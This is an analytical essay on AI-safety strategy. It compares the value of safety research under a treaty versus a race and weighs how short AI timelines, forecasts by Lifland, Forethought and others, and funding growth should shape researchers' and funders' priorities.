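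If a takeover never leads to a great future, then avoiding takeover gives a 42 in 72 chance of a great future under Plan A, or about 58%, and a 10 in 25 chance under Plan D, or 40%. So about 19 points of the 32-point difference in the plans' overall chances of a great future come from avoiding more takeovers, and the other 13 come from better prospects once takeover is avoided. Researchers who make AI systems safer in a race can help avoid takeover, but they can't do much to improve the prospects afterward.

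Each point that researchers add to the chance of survival within Plan D therefore adds only 0.4 points to the chance of a great future. To match the campaigner, they would have to raise the chance of survival in a race by about 2.1 points instead of 1.25. Someone who cares about what comes after survival has more reason to campaign for Plan A than someone who cares only about surviving.

The same adjustment lowers Plan D's share of the value of an equal push from 36% to 30% and raises the combined share of C and C+ to 43%. It also removes Plan B's advantage over C+. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding takeover five percentage points higher under Plan B than under C+, but puts the chance of a great future at 25% under both.

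### What a push costs, and what a point costs

The same change in log odds would take very different amounts of work under different plans. Lifland expects about 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D and a million under Plan A. He expects safety work to use as much computing power as 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for a year under Plan D, and 100 billion under Plan A.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much one researcher adds. Going from Plan D's 200 researcher-years to Plan A's million takes about 12.3 doublings, and survival rises from 25% to 72%, an increase of about 2.04 in log odds. If the extra research accounted for the whole difference and every doubling helped equally, each doubling would add about 0.17. Raising the log odds by 0.1 would then take about 100 extra researcher-years under Plan D and about 500,000 under Plan A.

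Plan A's 9% share of savable probability is misleading for a researcher who would join after a deal. One more person would make almost no difference by then, though someone who prepared before the deal could still make a difference.

The same model estimates how many extra researcher-years in a race would be worth as much as moving one percentage point of probability to Plan A. With each person's own estimates for Plan D and Lifland's for everything else, the number is about 155 for Kokotajlo, 100 for Lifland and 65 for Greenblatt. Their disagreement shrinks because Greenblatt expects five thousand times as much research to improve the odds far less, which makes each doubling worth less too. People who are optimistic about races may therefore overestimate how much one more researcher would help in a race.

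All three numbers are probably too low because they are based on the assumption that extra research is the only thing that makes Plan A safer. Plan A also gives people much more time. If extra research accounted for only half of the difference in safety, Lifland's number would rise from 100 to about 250.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for campaigners. If 50 people working for a year could move one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, campaigning would be the better use of their time on any of these estimates, but not if it took 5,000 people. Campaigners would also struggle to measure their effect. Estimates of Plan A's probability differ by a factor of five even among those who wrote it, so a rise from 9% to 10% would be too small for them to notice.

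## Whether short timelines change the answer

Lifland's estimates assume that the US starts attempting each plan in early 2029, but AI capable of a takeover might arrive before then. A treaty needs negotiators, inspectors and monitoring equipment, while companies can race with what they already have. Futures where powerful AI comes early are therefore more likely to be poorly governed, so which plans people should prepare for depends partly on their "timelines", their estimates of when such AI will arrive.

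The case for planning around short timelines depends on both how likely they are and how much safety effort could change the result if they happen. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2027 might decide, on that basis alone, to forget about treaties and help the few worried employees at a reckless company, but this would leave out the second factor.

### How soon forecasters expect it

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

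Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, which had estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI is already multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model.

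These forecasts can change faster than a person can change careers. Kokotajlo's middle estimate for when AI could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in August, before the large revision in November.

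Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are reacting too strongly. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. This doesn't show that the resulting systems would soon master other fields, because they might need data from those fields that takes time to collect. Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. By one model that Tadepalli cites, doubling this computing power relative to its usual trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

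In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. Erdil gave it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's middle estimate for the full automation of work is 2040. Even so, the two agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that either was high enough to make a serious plan necessary.

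People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly erred towards optimism, and their error was small.

Forecasters have done worse on politics than on technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's earlier predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* and found that the technical ones held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. The claim that worlds where AI comes early will be badly governed is a political forecast, so it deserves less confidence than the claim that AI will come early.

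### Forethought's three dates

In January 2026, Forethought compared worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies almost certainly builds transformative AI first. The world is much like the present one, with no binding international agreement and no major US government investment in safety research. People who work on AI safety have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well. AI capabilities then rise very quickly, which makes it easier for one company or government to gain a decisive advantage.

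By 2035, China might be ahead, and other companies may have overtaken today's leaders. Governments and businesses will have had years to get used to AI, and progress after automation will probably be slower. By 2045, China and the US will be about equally likely to lead. The safety field will have had almost two more decades to learn, and people may be able to use a lot of human-level AI labour before anything more powerful exists.

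Forethought separates two ways of improving the long-term future. One is to make a takeover less likely, and the other is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup. Preventing a takeover is worth more the better the future would be without one. The value of improving the future depends instead on how likely people are to avoid a takeover:

value of improving the future = rise in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

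To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill each multiplied the probabilities of four conditions. Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Estimates by | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything is avoided | Taylor | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| | MacAskill | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
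| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | Taylor | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| | MacAskill | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | Taylor | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| | MacAskill | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reason well and can strike deals with others | Taylor | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| | MacAskill | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future, out of 1** | Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
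| | MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Forethought concludes that the future is worth roughly 30% to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55% to 90% more than if it comes in 2045. (Taylor's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which would lower the 90% to about 75%.) The main drawbacks are a higher chance that a tiny group seizes power if automation comes early, and probably more influence for authoritarian countries, especially China, if it comes late.

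At the upper end of the estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. This comparison doesn't account for how likely each scenario is.

The 1.5 figure is fragile because most of 2035's advantage comes from the two conditions about values and reasoning. The lower risk of a tiny group taking control would alone make the future only 5% to 8% better in 2035 than in 2027. MacAskill felt "particularly un-confident" about the last condition. If it were equally likely to hold at both dates, 2035's advantage would shrink to between 19% and 30%.

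### Different advice for researchers and funders

Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well be able to cut risk by 50% more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one, so Forethought thinks they should focus on 2027. People who already understand the problem are especially valuable in that scenario because there would be little time to train anyone else.

Funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035. New organisations can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, but they can grow enough to do so over a decade. If takeoff is slower, funders may also be able to use AIs as researchers, kept under control and about as capable as people. They could add thousands of these AIs far more easily than they could hire thousands of people.

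Growth rates are another reason for the difference. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, at 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make the community two to six times as big. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of progress, one extra researcher would add between half and a sixth as much in 2035 as in 2027. A funder can offset this by investing, but a researcher cannot save up working hours. A fund that grew as fast as the field would still supply the same share of the field's budget in 2035.

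Forethought tentatively advises people who want to improve the future, rather than prevent a takeover, to plan for AI arriving around 2045. A takeover is less likely if AI arrives late, and their work is wasted if one happens. Forethought isn't sure whether such work would be easier or harder by then. Researchers would understand the problem better, but they would probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI, particularly if that was the Chinese government.

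The assumed arrival date of AI also affects ordinary decisions. Teaching school pupils about AI safety, backing candidates for state office and helping to build a safety field in China all take years to pay off. A detailed plan that uses only existing safety techniques is most useful if AI comes soon.

### Giving early worlds extra weight

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, published a proposal that leans much further towards early dates. The funder's *Timelines to what?* argues that people should plan around when the most important decisions about AI will happen, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability. Some of those decisions come before AI reaches that level, and others years later.

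The calculation starts with Greenblatt's estimate of how those decisions are spread over time, then weights each period by how much difference a person's work could make in it. Worlds before 2029 count three times as much as those from 2029 to 2036, and worlds after 2036 count a third as much.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
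| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Greenblatt also gives the reasons for the higher multiplier. If AI comes late, many more people will be working on the problem, including world leaders, and existing projects will have had time to succeed. If it comes soon, people already know roughly which companies and governments will be involved and how the systems will work, so they can target their efforts more precisely.

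Coefficient Giving applies this to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. They would miss the 15% of decisions made before 2029 but be 40% better at influencing the 45% made from 2029 through 2036. Without the multipliers, the degree scores 63 and starting work immediately scores 60. With them, the degree scores about 61 and starting immediately scores 87.

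There is very little evidence for the multipliers. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024, and Coefficient Giving says they are quite possibly "totally wrong". If early worlds counted twice as heavily instead of three times, and the latest ones half as heavily, the share before 2029 would fall from 44% to 32%. With no multipliers, it would be 15%.

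At the growth rates above, one person's work would count between two and six times as much in 2027 as in 2035, so a multiplier of three seems plausible for a researcher. But this accounts only for how neglected the work is. If the multiplier applies only to reducing takeover risk, Forethought's estimates of the value of the future would lower it from three to between 2 and 2.3.

Greenblatt's 15% also predates METR's assessment of Anthropic. If half of the important decisions came before 2029, and the shares of later periods shrank in proportion, the same multipliers would put 81% of the weight on the period before 2029. Without multipliers, that period would get 50%, so someone who accepts the latest forecasts has good reason to prepare for early AI even if the multipliers should be ignored.

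### Optimists and pessimists

Worlds where AI arrives early are also riskier, but whether that is a reason to focus on them depends on how large the risk is. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* describes an argument for each side. People who think catastrophe is unlikely should expect most of the danger to be in unusually early worlds, so they should work on reducing it there. People who think catastrophe is very likely should expect survival to depend on AI arriving late, so playing to their outs means working on late worlds.

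Both arguments follow from the logistic curve. Suppose an optimist gives people a 60% chance of survival if AI comes early and 95% if it comes late. A small push is then worth about five times as much in the early world. For a pessimist who puts the chances at 2% and 30%, the same push is worth nearly eleven times as much in the late world. The two agree that early arrival is more dangerous but disagree about which world to work on.

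The pessimist's conclusion is less secure if worlds where AI arrives early also have far too few researchers. Under Cotton-Barratt's threshold model, extra work in those worlds could then help a lot despite the low odds.

Delaney finds the case for focusing on early dates slightly stronger overall, and suggests that people focus on roughly the 30th percentile of their timelines, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that powerful AI will have arrived. Delaney admits that this is very simplistic and says people should specialise, with staff at leading AI companies concentrating on very early dates and secondary school students on later ones, even if they all make the same forecast.

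### Whether early work carries over

Uncertainty about the date matters less if work aimed at an early arrival is also useful later. A researcher who prepares for 2027 has time to choose a new project if the arrival comes later, but one who prepares for 2040 won't have time to switch if it comes in 2027. Delaney counts this as a reason to start with short timelines, and Forethought agrees that such work builds a group of researchers who could move on to other problems.

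The main objection is that some work cannot be hurried later. Suppose a movement doubles every three years. If people start it now, it will be eight times as big in nine years, but if they spend the first six on emergencies, it will only have doubled by then. Some international agreements may have the same problem, since each step has to wait for the one before. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that the date is too uncertain to plan around a single year, and that founding organisations, building research fields and doing basic research keep much of their value.

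Acting on a short deadline can also do lasting damage. A company that speeds up because it expects a rival to get there first shortens everyone's timelines, and cannot undo that if the rival turns out to have been years behind. If campaigners tell officials that disaster will come in 2027 and it doesn't, those officials may be less willing to meet them in 2030.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that slow research is useful even if AI comes soon. People could hand an unfinished research programme to the first capable AI researchers, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgment about what to study. This helps only if those systems are honest enough to do the work and people have time to use the results. Still, it gives a researcher with a promising ten-year project a reason to write down the main ideas now rather than abandon them.

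### When probability and leverage pull apart

News that AI is coming sooner raises the probability of futures where it arrives early, but safety work in those futures can also be less effective because people have less time to finish it.

Suppose a researcher must choose between two projects. The early project raises the chance of survival by three percentage points if an intelligence explosion comes before 2029, and does nothing otherwise. The later project raises it by one point if the explosion comes after that, when the future is worth 1.4 times as much, a figure near the middle of Forethought's range. The project figures are invented, but the 20% is Erdil's upper estimate and the 50% is just below Kokotajlo's.

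| Assumptions | Value of the early project | Value of the later project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of early AI, early project adds 3 points | 0.2 × 3 = 0.60 | 0.8 × 1 × 1.4 = 1.12 |
| 50% chance of early AI, early project adds 3 points | 0.5 × 3 = 1.50 | 0.5 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.70 |
| 50% chance of early AI, early project adds 1 point | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.70 |

At Erdil's probability, the researcher should choose the later project, but at Kokotajlo's the early project is twice as good as the later one. If the evidence for Kokotajlo's probability also means that the researcher has one year instead of three, and can achieve only a third of the early project's benefit, the later project is better again. The early project then has a lower expected benefit than it had at Erdil's probability, even though early AI is two and a half times as likely.

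With a 50% chance of early AI, the early project must add more than 1.4 points to be the better choice, and with a 20% chance it must add more than 5.6. Before changing projects, a researcher who reads a new forecast should therefore ask what they could still finish by the new date.

These probabilities aren't fixed either. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially slows down, and they conclude from their forecast that companies urgently need to pause, ideally together and with an international agreement to follow. They see a short timeline as a reason for coordination because they don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo told Patel that the US should stop antagonising China if people think they will eventually need a treaty. Officials could start doing this whichever of the two is right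 about the date.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it relies on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. By these standards, a treaty campaign with nothing to offer before 2030 is too slow, and a safety group that spends its entire budget next year has no fallback.
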